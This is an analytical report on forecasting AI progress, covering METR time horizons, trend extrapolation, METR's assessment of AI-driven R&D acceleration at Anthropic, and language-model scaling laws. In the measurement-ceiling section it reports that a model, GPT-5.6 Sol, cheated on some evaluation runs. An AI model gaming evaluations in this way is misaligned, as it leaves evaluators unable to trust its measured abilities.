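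*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, fits a line to each of two windows, one from 2019 and one from 2023, and draws a range around each. To get each range, it resamples the models 10,000 times, refits the line each time, and reports the middle 90% of the results. The paper warns that this range reflects variation among the models but not the uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks. Each range also covers only one window, so a reader who doesn't know which window is right should consider both ranges.

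### The forecasts against the 2026 results

The twelve months in the table ended in November 2026. On 20 November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months (110 days).

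METR dates a horizon by the model's release, and AFP reported that OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September, a little over nine months after Opus 4.5. For that date, the three windows forecast 14, 24 and 49 hours. A working week is about 40 hours, so the window since 2024 is the closest, at 49. The window since 2023 gave a closer forecast of 37 hours, but not for the release date.

A gap of less than three months between the two dates changed which forecast looks best. The press figure is also a round number, and METR used a new set of tasks for which most of the human completion times are estimates. The result is fairly clear evidence against the line from 2019, which is too low by a factor of two or more on either date, but it isn't enough to choose between the two shorter windows. Cotra's range just about includes the result.

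### The measurement ceiling

The horizon has no upper limit, but METR can measure it only up to a point. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model solves and longer tasks that it fails. Lee explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which made it difficult to put an upper bound on its ability. After the March 2026 correction, METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR described the measurement as "extremely noisy."

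A simplified calculation shows why the top of the range is so unstable. If all 31 of the long tasks took people 16 hours and b were again 0.7, a model that solved 60% of them would have a horizon of 24 hours. Solving three more tasks would raise its success rate to about 70% and its horizon to 37 hours, and another three would raise the horizon to 63 hours. Six tasks would nearly triple the horizon, and all three horizons are longer than any task in the set.

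METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. Like METR, *The Customer Is the Builder* excludes models above that limit from its fitted lines. This avoids unreliable measurements but can bias the slope. If two equally strong models happen to be measured at 12 and 20 hours, the rule keeps only the lower result. A better fit would include the second model as "at least 16 hours", using statistical methods for incomplete measurements.

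Shorter tasks offer a partial check, because METR has many more short tasks than long ones. The 80% horizon depends mostly on tasks well below the limit. A reader commenting on *METR Time Horizons* points out that the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 lies almost on the straight line through the earlier models o3 and GPT-5.2, while its 50% horizon jumped. The two horizons had previously moved together, so part of the jump was probably noise.

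The extreme case is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In June 2026 METR gave three values for its 50% horizon, 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. An evaluator can count such a run as a failure because the model did not do the task as intended, count it as a success because it got the marks, or leave it out. This choice would move a weaker model's curve only a little, but a model near the ceiling has so few failures that rescoring some runs can push the 50% point far past the longest task.

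The highest of the three values is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings, or about 20 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. The trends from the three windows would have given about 11, 16 and 28 hours for seven months after Opus 4.5. The lowest value for Sol agrees with the slowest trend, and the other two are far above the fastest. METR did not regard any of the three Sol values as robust, and a forecast that started from one of them would depend mostly on a decision about scoring.

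### Is the line too neat?

Some people distrust METR's chart because it is so orderly. The date of a model's release doesn't cause its ability, and the models on the line improved for different reasons. Some were much larger than their predecessors, while others had better training data or learned to reason at length. GPT-2 and GPT-3 also came from a small field with modest budgets, while later models came from an expensive race. Yet for years a single doubling time seemed to fit them all. Perhaps many researchers tried to chart AI progress, and the one who found a straight line became famous while the untidy charts went unpublished. In that case, the neatness would be a result of selection and no reason to expect the line to continue.

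Part of the reply is that almost any measure of ability would have risen over this period, because computing power, data, spending and training efficiency all grew. A logarithmic scale also makes large departures from the trend look small. The early points are weaker evidence for the trend than they appear. GPT-3's horizon is about 8 seconds on the chart, but anything from 4 to 30 seconds would have been roughly on the line. The pace has also changed, with a doubling time since 2024 that is less than half the figure for the whole period.

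Selection can explain why a trend fits past results neatly, but it can't affect the results of models that did not yet exist when METR published the chart in March 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the latest model on the original chart, has a horizon of 60 minutes in the January 2026 table. With a doubling every seven months, the frontier should have reached about 2 hours and 25 minutes when Opus 4.5 came out, nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR measured Opus 4.5's horizon at 5 hours and 20 minutes, and even the bottom of its interval, 2 hours and 50 minutes, is above the forecast. Growth had continued, at closer to one doubling every four months.

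The published line was thus good evidence that horizons would keep growing, but a poor estimate of how fast. METR revised its tasks in the meantime, which could have reintroduced some selection, but Opus 4.5's horizon on the old tasks was still 4 hours and 49 minutes. METR has also found similar exponential trends in other fields, with very different horizons, which would be a strange coincidence if the original line resulted only from a lucky choice of tasks.

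## Whether a trend will slow, hold or speed up

The forecasts from METR's time horizons all assume that the doubling time stays the same. A common objection is that every exponential trend eventually runs into a limit and levels off into an S-curve. This is true, but it doesn't help a forecaster predict when the levelling off will begin, because an S-curve is hard to distinguish from an exponential until it is well on its way to its ceiling.

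### How long a ceiling stays hidden

The standard S-curve is the logistic curve. If x is the quantity, K its ceiling and r its initial growth rate, then

growth rate of x = r × (1 − x / K)

At 5% of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 95% of its initial value. It falls to half when x reaches half of K, the inflection point where the curve begins to flatten. The table applies the formula to a quantity that at first doubles every 131 days, METR's estimate for time horizons since 2023.

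| Share of the ceiling reached | Growth rate compared with the start | Current doubling time | Time left until the inflection point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 132 days | 29 months |
| 5% | 95% | 138 days | 18 months |
| 10% | 90% | 146 days | 14 months |
| 20% | 80% | 164 days | 9 months |
| 50% | 50% | 262 days | none |

METR's 95% interval for this doubling time is 107 to 161 days, so a forecaster could not detect an increase to 138 or 146 days. The doubling time at 20% of the ceiling is just outside the interval, but forecasters measure growth over several years, and the average over the previous three years would still be only 136 days.

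The forecast depends heavily on where the ceiling is, even while the data show no visible slowing. If the 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 5% of the ceiling, the ceiling is about 107 hours, and the horizon two years later will be 76 hours. If it was 1%, the ceiling is 533 hours and the forecast is 173 hours. With no ceiling, the forecast is 254 hours. The initial doubling times in these three cases differ by only a week, so a lack of visible slowing rules out only ceilings that are already close.

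### Flattening curves fitted to METR's data

METR rejected an S-shaped curve because it saw no slowdown. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) disputed this. It fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper was published. GPT-5, released two months after the inflection point, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so if GPT-5 lies near the curve, the ceiling is about four and a half hours at most.

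Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed that level. It came out days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and is not in the data that Ge and colleagues used. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gave its horizon as about 4 hours and 49 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models, which could be cited in the paper's defence. But Claude Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as the paper with a horizon of about 12 hours, and by September the best model could reportedly finish tasks that take a person a working week.

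The logistic curve had looked much better than the exponential on the data available, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's curve. However, this measure uses the horizons themselves rather than their logarithms, which gives nearly all the weight to the last few models. An error of 30% counts as 36 minutes for a two-hour horizon but less than a second for GPT-2's. This puts METR's curve at a disadvantage, because METR's method minimises errors in the logarithm. The logistic curve also has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested each curve only on the data they had fitted it to. They say they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

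They also fitted a model in which a system's horizon is the product of two components, its basic ability as a language model and its ability to reason at length. Each component follows its own logistic curve, with a fitted inflection point of November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning. This model agreed with METR's exponential until about July 2026 and levelled off afterwards. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon, METR's original doubling time of seven months gives a horizon of roughly five hours in July 2026, and Opus 4.6 had already reached more than twice that by February. The two-component model was therefore also too low, though for the first few months it was no lower than METR's exponential.

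The idea behind it still holds despite the bad forecast. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several logistic curves grows roughly exponentially until the last component levels off. In their simplified version, where all the components are equally steep, the growth rate is roughly proportional to the number that have not yet levelled off. With three components, the rate falls from three units to two, then one, then zero. Growth can never speed up unless someone adds a component. METR's horizons did speed up after 2023, so a new or steeper component must have been added, and reasoning is the obvious candidate. Continued growth then depends on researchers finding another advance of that size, and Ge and colleagues say that this can be judged only from knowledge of the field.

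The airspeed record rose through a series of engine generations, from propellers to turbojets to ramjets, each of which improved until it neared its physical limit. The record stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

### The "as long again" rule

The airspeed example comes from *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander accepts that all exponentials end but objects to people who assume that they are ending now. He lists forecasts that made this mistake, putting the Wharton paper first. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would level off in countries where they kept falling at a constant pace, and the energy scenarios discussed earlier wrongly projected a similar levelling-off for solar power. Because the list contains only failures, it shows that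 forecasters can predict a plateau too early, but not how often such predictions are wrong.

Alexander recommends studying the causes of a trend where possible. When nobody understands a trend, he proposes assuming that it will last about as long again as it already has, a default he calls Lindy's Law. For example, an eruption within the hour is quite likely at a geyser that last erupted ten minutes ago, but a visitor shouldn't expect one if the last eruption was 100,000 years ago. People often date the present era of AI progress from 2019, so the default forecast in 2026 is that the trend will last another seven years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two.

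The 22% follows from an assumption about when we happen to observe the trend. Suppose we come across it at a random moment in its life, so that the fraction already over is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A trend that is a years old lasts at least b more years only if that fraction is a / (a + b) or less, and therefore

P(the trend lasts at least b more years) = a / (a + b)

If a trend has lasted seven years (a = 7), its chance of surviving two more (b = 2) is 7/9, and its chance of ending within that time is 2/9, or 22%. The total lifetime has a Pareto distribution with a shape parameter of 1. The median remaining lifetime is seven years, because the chance of survival is one half when b = a. The mean is infinite because the chance of a very long lifetime shrinks so slowly.

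Alexander calls the seven years a median in one passage and an average in another. If seven further years is the mean, the shape parameter must be 2, which squares the chance of survival. The chance that the trend ends within two years is then 1 − (7/9)², or 40%, and the median falls to 2.9 years. Alexander wonders what a Pareto distribution means for AI, and the data don't determine which shape to use.

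The trend's starting date affects the estimate just as much. Alexander counts from the last time the trend changed shape. Epoch AI finds such a change in April 2024. Counting from then makes the present trend about 2.6 years old in November 2026 and raises the chance of another change within two years to 43%, even with a shape parameter of 1. The next change could also be a speed-up, so neither the 22% nor the 43% is the probability of a slowdown.

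We also probably don't observe AI at a random moment, because people write about a trend when it has become spectacular, which may or may not be late in its life. A more serious objection is that we know more about AI progress than a visitor knows about a strange geyser. The trend uses exponentially growing amounts of money, chips and electricity, and anyone can estimate roughly how long that growth can continue. Alexander makes the same point against people who doubt the trend, asking them to state their model of data-centre growth and better algorithms, but people who expect the trend to hold should state theirs too.

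### What could bend the curve

If one input, such as computing power, stopped growing, progress would probably slow rather than stop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that 46% of the growth in time horizons comes from better algorithms and the rest from growth in computing power. If computing power stopped growing while algorithms improved as before, the doubling time would rise from 131 days to 285. The 46% share is uncertain, and its range of 31% to 71% implies a doubling time of 185 to 423 days. If computing power kept growing at half the rate, the doubling time would be about 179 days. These figures are probably too optimistic, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, so a shortage would slow algorithmic progress too.

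Money sets a limit that is easy to calculate. Tom's Hardware put the capital spending that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned for 2026 at about $725 billion, 77% more than the year before. Four more years of growth at that rate would bring it to about $7 trillion in 2030, nearly a quarter of what the American economy now produces in a year. Spending growth will almost certainly have slowed by then, unless AI has brought in more revenue than any industry ever has. Cheaper chips would partly offset the slowdown, since a given sum buys more computing power each year. A shortage of chips or electricity would also slow growth, but forecasters should see it coming, because chip factories and power stations take years to build.

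Developers can also slow down on purpose, as some did in 2026. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and the Associated Press reported a further pause in September, which OpenAI said would last until it was confident in new safeguards. A pause delays progress but doesn't necessarily change the pace afterwards. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, a two-week delay lowers it at any later date by about 7%, and a six-month delay lowers it by a factor of 2.6.

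These figures assume that every leading developer waits. If only the leader stops and a rival is three months behind, the frontier is delayed by at most about three months, however long the leader pauses. A longer delay would require an agreement among developers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry in September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it. A forecaster therefore has to judge politics as well as technology, including whether competitors would keep an agreement, which cannot be read from a fitted curve.

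### The break in 2024

The best-documented change in pace so far was a speed-up. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI dated it to April 2024, using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. After that date, the best score rose by about 15 points a year, nearly twice as fast as before.

Epoch AI's April 2026 study of four measures of ability tested whether the trend in each had changed and what form the change took. It fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early part of each record and tested how well they predicted the later part. On the three measures that had sped up, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. But several curves that keep getting steeper did nearly as well. Choosing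 one of these curves instead of the straight lines makes little difference to a forecast six months ahead, but the gap grows over time and is large after five years.

Part of the faster pace may be temporary. Developers at first spent little on training models to reason, so that spending could grow much faster than their total budgets. Once it makes up a large share of those budgets, it can grow only as fast as they do.

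Apparent speed-ups can also have more ordinary explanations. After Claude Mythos Preview scored well above trend in the spring of 2026, Todd listed several in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The result might have been a fluke. Anthropic had lagged on the Capabilities Index and might just have caught up. It might also have made an unusually large increase in training compute, which it could not keep repeating and which would bring forward progress that was coming anyway. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. In each case, a line fitted through the jump would be too steep, and later models would fall below it.

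### METR's report on Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, suggests that later models did not fall back. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used Anthropic's models for free.

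METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main published evidence is the models' scores on Anthropic's own version of the Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is less certain than this interval suggests and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

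The interval reflects only the scatter of the scores. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understate what its models could do, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The first explanation would weaken the finding considerably, because the ratio is calculated by dividing by the early growth rate. If the true early rate was 20% higher than measured, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6.

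Outsiders can't repeat the measurement, because it depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter, thezvi, that the results from the public models alone could reflect a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models rule out that explanation, and adding the recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR also warns that the index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, and that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But it says the estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes understated the models' practical effects.

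### What is driving the speed-up

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* how METR weighed other possible causes. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build even better ones. METR found that Anthropic's use of computing power for training was growing, but no faster than before. A burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration in late 2025 but could not explain why it lasted.

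The 80% applies to the increase in pace, not to the pace itself. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, the increase is 0.9, and other causes account for a fifth of that, or 0.18. Without AI's help the pace would be about 1.18 times the old one, so AI multiplies it by about 1.6. Anthropic's staff report much larger effects. The Indian Express describes informal polls in which users of the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. They may be exaggerating, or they may be right about their own tasks while progress depends on other things, such as how long experiments take to finish.

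Sceptics give more weight to spending. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, reports two early objections from David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind in a personal capacity. One is that the redactions leave the report with too little rigorous evidence. The other is that Anthropic's progress seems to come from increasing its spending on computing power even faster than its models' abilities are growing. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano also attribute much of the speed-up to rising inputs.

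METR's finding about training compute only partly answers this. Steady growth in training compute can explain steady progress but not faster progress. However, Anthropic also pays for computing power to run experiments and the AI systems that assist its researchers. If that spending has risen quickly, AI may be directly causing the acceleration while rising spending sustains it, and the acceleration will fade once spending growth slows. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power, including computing power for experiments, for the next twelve months. It is not confident of this, because its view of particular bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

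Readers can't settle the dispute, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the 80% figure still rests on METR's judgement, so it is an informed opinion rather than a measurement.

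### Will the acceleration feed on itself?

A doubled pace is a large change, but it need not lead to a runaway. In the simplest model of self-improvement, each unit of progress makes AI better at research and so produces a further f units, which produce f² more, and so on. The total is

1 + f + f² + … = 1 / (1 − f)

If f is less than 1, the loop multiplies progress by a fixed amount. At f = 1 the sum is infinite, and progress would sustain itself. METR's figures imply that AI multiplies the pace by about 1.6, which corresponds to f = 0.38. The loop would have to be about 2.6 times as strong for progress to sustain itself.

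Two months before METR's report, the futurist Ramez Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to cause a runaway, based on the data then available. If his model works like this one, f was between 0.1 and 0.2. METR's result suggests a stronger loop, but still well short of a runaway. However, f may rise as AI takes over more of the research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helps human researchers at present, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. Diminishing returns would lower f as the easier improvements run out.

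According to Mowshowitz, Benjamin Todd extrapolated the rise in automation in Anthropic's internal figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. This forecast has the weaknesses of any extrapolation from a short trend in a percentage. Cautious forecasts don't have a good record either. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

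Anthropic has since based a safety decision on a forecast of this kind. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules it wrote for itself, includes a threshold at which progress doubles and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company can meet the threshold by observing such a doubling or by expecting one. The drawback of waiting to observe it is that test scores show faster progress only after the research behind them is over.

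In August Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed that threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. METR calculated that the figures in the private version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97. METR's later estimate had an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2.

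On 10 November Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects "from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the filing is about the company's future research and the earlier statement is about a single model. However, as Zinner notes, the filing does not name the future models or give the size or date of the acceleration they are supposed to bring. Without those details, nobody outside the company will be able to check the forecast.

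## What scaling laws can and cannot predict

All the forecasts so far extend performance over time. A forecaster can instead estimate how much training compute the next models will use and apply a scaling law. But to forecast that "the best model will score 80% on this test in 2028", the forecaster has to use compute to predict a model's loss, its score on the test, and the date. Compute predicts loss very reliably as long as the developer keeps the same training recipe. Loss predicts task scores much less reliably, and the date depends on spending, hardware and research, which scaling laws don't describe.

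### From compute to loss

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on one token is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The average over many tokens is the model's loss, and lower is better. A model with a loss of 2.66 typically gives the right token a probability of about 7%.

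Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They found that when a developer divides compute well between a larger model and more training, the loss follows a power law:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant, about 310 million petaflop-days (a petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations). Increasing the compute tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a drop of about 11%. The loss falls from 2.66 at one petaflop-day to 2.37 at ten, and the typical probability of the right token rises from 7% to 9%. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. Similar formulas, with exponents of 0.076 and 0.095, link the loss to the number of parameters and the amount of data.

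If compute grew without limit, this formula would bring the loss to zero, which is impossible because nobody can predict every next word. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening in their data but noted that it had to come eventually. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

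N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains because text is unpredictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from limited model size, which shrinks as N grows, and the extra loss from limited training, which shrinks as D grows.

Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to build Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With other researchers' corrected constants, the formula gives it a loss of 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974, where the first term is the floor. Ten times the compute, divided equally between size and data, would reduce the loss to 1.921. This is a fall of less than 3%, compared with 11% under the older law, because most of the loss is the floor. The part above the floor would still fall by a third.

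The two groups also disagreed about how to use additional compute. Given ten times as much, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times as large with 1.8 times the data, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about 3.2 times. Developers had followed the older advice for two years. Part of the difference came from the learning rate, which controls how much each step of training changes the model. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it on the same schedule in every run, which made short runs look worse than necessary. A scaling law can accurately describe one way of training and still poorly predict the results of a better one.

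The newer law also had an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of its data points from the colours in a published chart and refitted the formula. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the law's lead authors later confirmed. The resulting confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues probably did fewer than 500. The correction raised the estimated floor on loss from 1.69 to 1.82. A forecaster using the original constants would have overestimated by about 45% how much of Chinchilla's loss further scaling could remove.

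*(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that the choice of formula, training setup and fitting method can significantly change a study's conclusions. Many papers also leave out details needed to repeat the work.

### What OpenAI predicted for GPT-4

The best-known prediction of this kind for a leading model is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models trained in the same way, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without looking at partial results, OpenAI used this curve to predict the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. OpenAI describes the prediction as highly accurate, and its chart shows GPT-4 on the fitted curve, but the report gives no figure for the error.

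OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth as much compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. OpenAI reports that its prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as accurate for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

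This is good evidence, since OpenAI committed to its prediction in advance and extrapolated a long way. But the formula predicts the average logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined if a model never solves a problem. OpenAI therefore had to restrict the calculation to problems that every small model could solve at least once, given enough attempts. The method can predict how an ability will improve if small models already have it to a slight degree, but it can't predict when a model will first acquire an ability that they lack.

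OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. One example was Hindsight Neglect, a task on which performance had fallen as models got larger. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so a forecaster who extended it would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

### Why task scores are harder to predict

Models with similar loss can differ greatly in ability. Chinchilla used roughly the same amount of training compute as Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters but much less training data. By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's loss should be only about 1.3% lower than Gopher's. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than seven points higher than Gopher.

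Some abilities also seem to appear suddenly as models grow. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) describes the dispute over these "emergent" abilities. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues pointed to tasks on which models below a certain size score no better than chance, so their scores can't be used to predict how larger models will do. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of metric can create such jumps.

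A simple calculation illustrates the reply. Suppose a model solves a problem only if it gets ten steps right, and it gets each step right with probability p. Its score is then p¹⁰, which goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35% as p rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%. Measuring only the score therefore makes steady improvement on single steps look like a sudden leap.

This helps forecasters but solves only part of the problem. Users care whether the whole answer is right, so the forecaster has to convert the smooth measure back into a score, and the conversion magnifies errors. If p is 90%, give or take two points, the score is anywhere from 28% to 43%. Some jumps also remain when researchers change the metric. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), well-chosen metrics make task scores less irregular, but some irregularity remains.

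*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces a difficulty specific to multiple-choice tests to the probabilities that models give to wrong answers. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 30%, but also raises that of one wrong answer from 10% to 35%. The model has become better at predicting the right answer but now gets the question wrong. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong answers as well.

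Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to use.

The results also depended on details that should not matter much. Researchers compare models trained on different data by measuring their loss on the same text, and changing that text could reverse which training data seemed better for a task. Lourie and colleagues then compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, rose and fell in one group's results but followed a clean curve in the other's.

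Forecasters should not treat the 39% as a fixed property of AI systems. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, one group found no trend only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues say that better methods may overcome some of these difficulties. Still, forecasters should check that a task scales smoothly before extending its curve, since on this evidence most tasks do not.

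Loss predicts ability better when models are trained on the same data. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a finding that such models have about the same abilities when their loss is the same, even if they differ in size, design or the way they divide text into tokens. Models from rival developers learn from different data, so the finding is little help in comparing them. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on ordinary web text. The correlation with their ranking on six hard tests was only 0.36, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

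### Forecasting scores from small models

Several recent methods try to forecast task scores anyway. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested a formula like the one OpenAI had used for HumanEval. They gave the Pythia models, a public family with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, 128 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark and 128 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. They then predicted the result of the model trained with the most compute, about 2 × 10²² FLOP, using only the results of models trained with less.

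On GSM8K, the forecasts were useful only if the smaller models used to make them included some with at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. Without such models, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. With them, the error for a single attempt levelled off at about 10% of the negative logarithm of the pass rate. For a true pass rate of 50%, this means a forecast between 47% and 54%. For a true rate of 2%, it means a forecast between 1.4% and 3%, a range of less than two percentage points in which the highest forecast is about twice the lowest.

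Schaeffer and colleagues got much steadier constants with a different measure. For each problem, they calculated the probability that a model gave to a correct worked solution, and related this to the model's pass rate. The constants stayed stable even when they used models with up to 100,000 times less compute than the target. But the forecasts were no more accurate overall, and anyone using this relation to forecast a future model's pass rate would first have to forecast the probability itself.

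The weakness of all such methods is that small models often score close to zero. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, deal with this by giving the models help. In one version, the small model writes its answer jointly with a stronger model that has seen the solution. A number H sets how much influence the stronger model has, and H = 0 is the ordinary test. Accuracy rises smoothly with H, and more help has much the same effect as more compute. The researchers therefore fit one S-shaped curve to

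β₁ × log₁₀(compute) + β₂ × H + β₃

and then set H to zero to forecast the unaided score of a larger model.

They tried this on Delphi, a series of models trained with the same recipe and increasing amounts of compute. The models trained with 10²⁰ FLOP or less scored no more than about 2% on GSM8K. The method used these models to predict the score of a model trained with 10²³ FLOP to within 3 points of the actual 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the unaided scores gave a prediction 13 points too low. Its prediction was still 12 points too low when the fit included models trained with up to 10²² FLOP, a tenth of the target's compute.

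In one case, hints extended the useful range from a factor of 100 to a factor of 1,000. Across Delphi and several families of finished models, on tests that included part of Humanity's Last Exam, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. An error of 21 points is easy to improve on, however. Fitted to two small Qwen2.5 models, the ordinary curve predicted that the largest model would score nearly 100% on a mathematics competition, but it scored 12%. Predicting zero would have missed by only 12 points, while the hinted forecast missed by 3.

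The results also depend on repeated training runs. Van Adrichem and colleagues got an average error of 3.3 points on Delphi when they used several runs at most compute levels, but 10.2 points when they used only the original runs. Delphi was the only one of their five model families that its developers had built for measuring scaling, so nobody yet knows how well the method works elsewhere. The method also needs worked solutions to the test.

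Patel and colleagues also use worked solutions, but the model reads them instead of solving the problem. They measure how well it predicts each token and give more weight to the tokens that seem to matter. A combination of such measures ranked the 18 reasoning models with a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for ordinary loss. The approach also roughly halved the error in forecasts of accuracy later in a training run, though only over an 18-fold increase in compute. A forecaster can use the ranking to choose between models, but not to predict what any of them will score.

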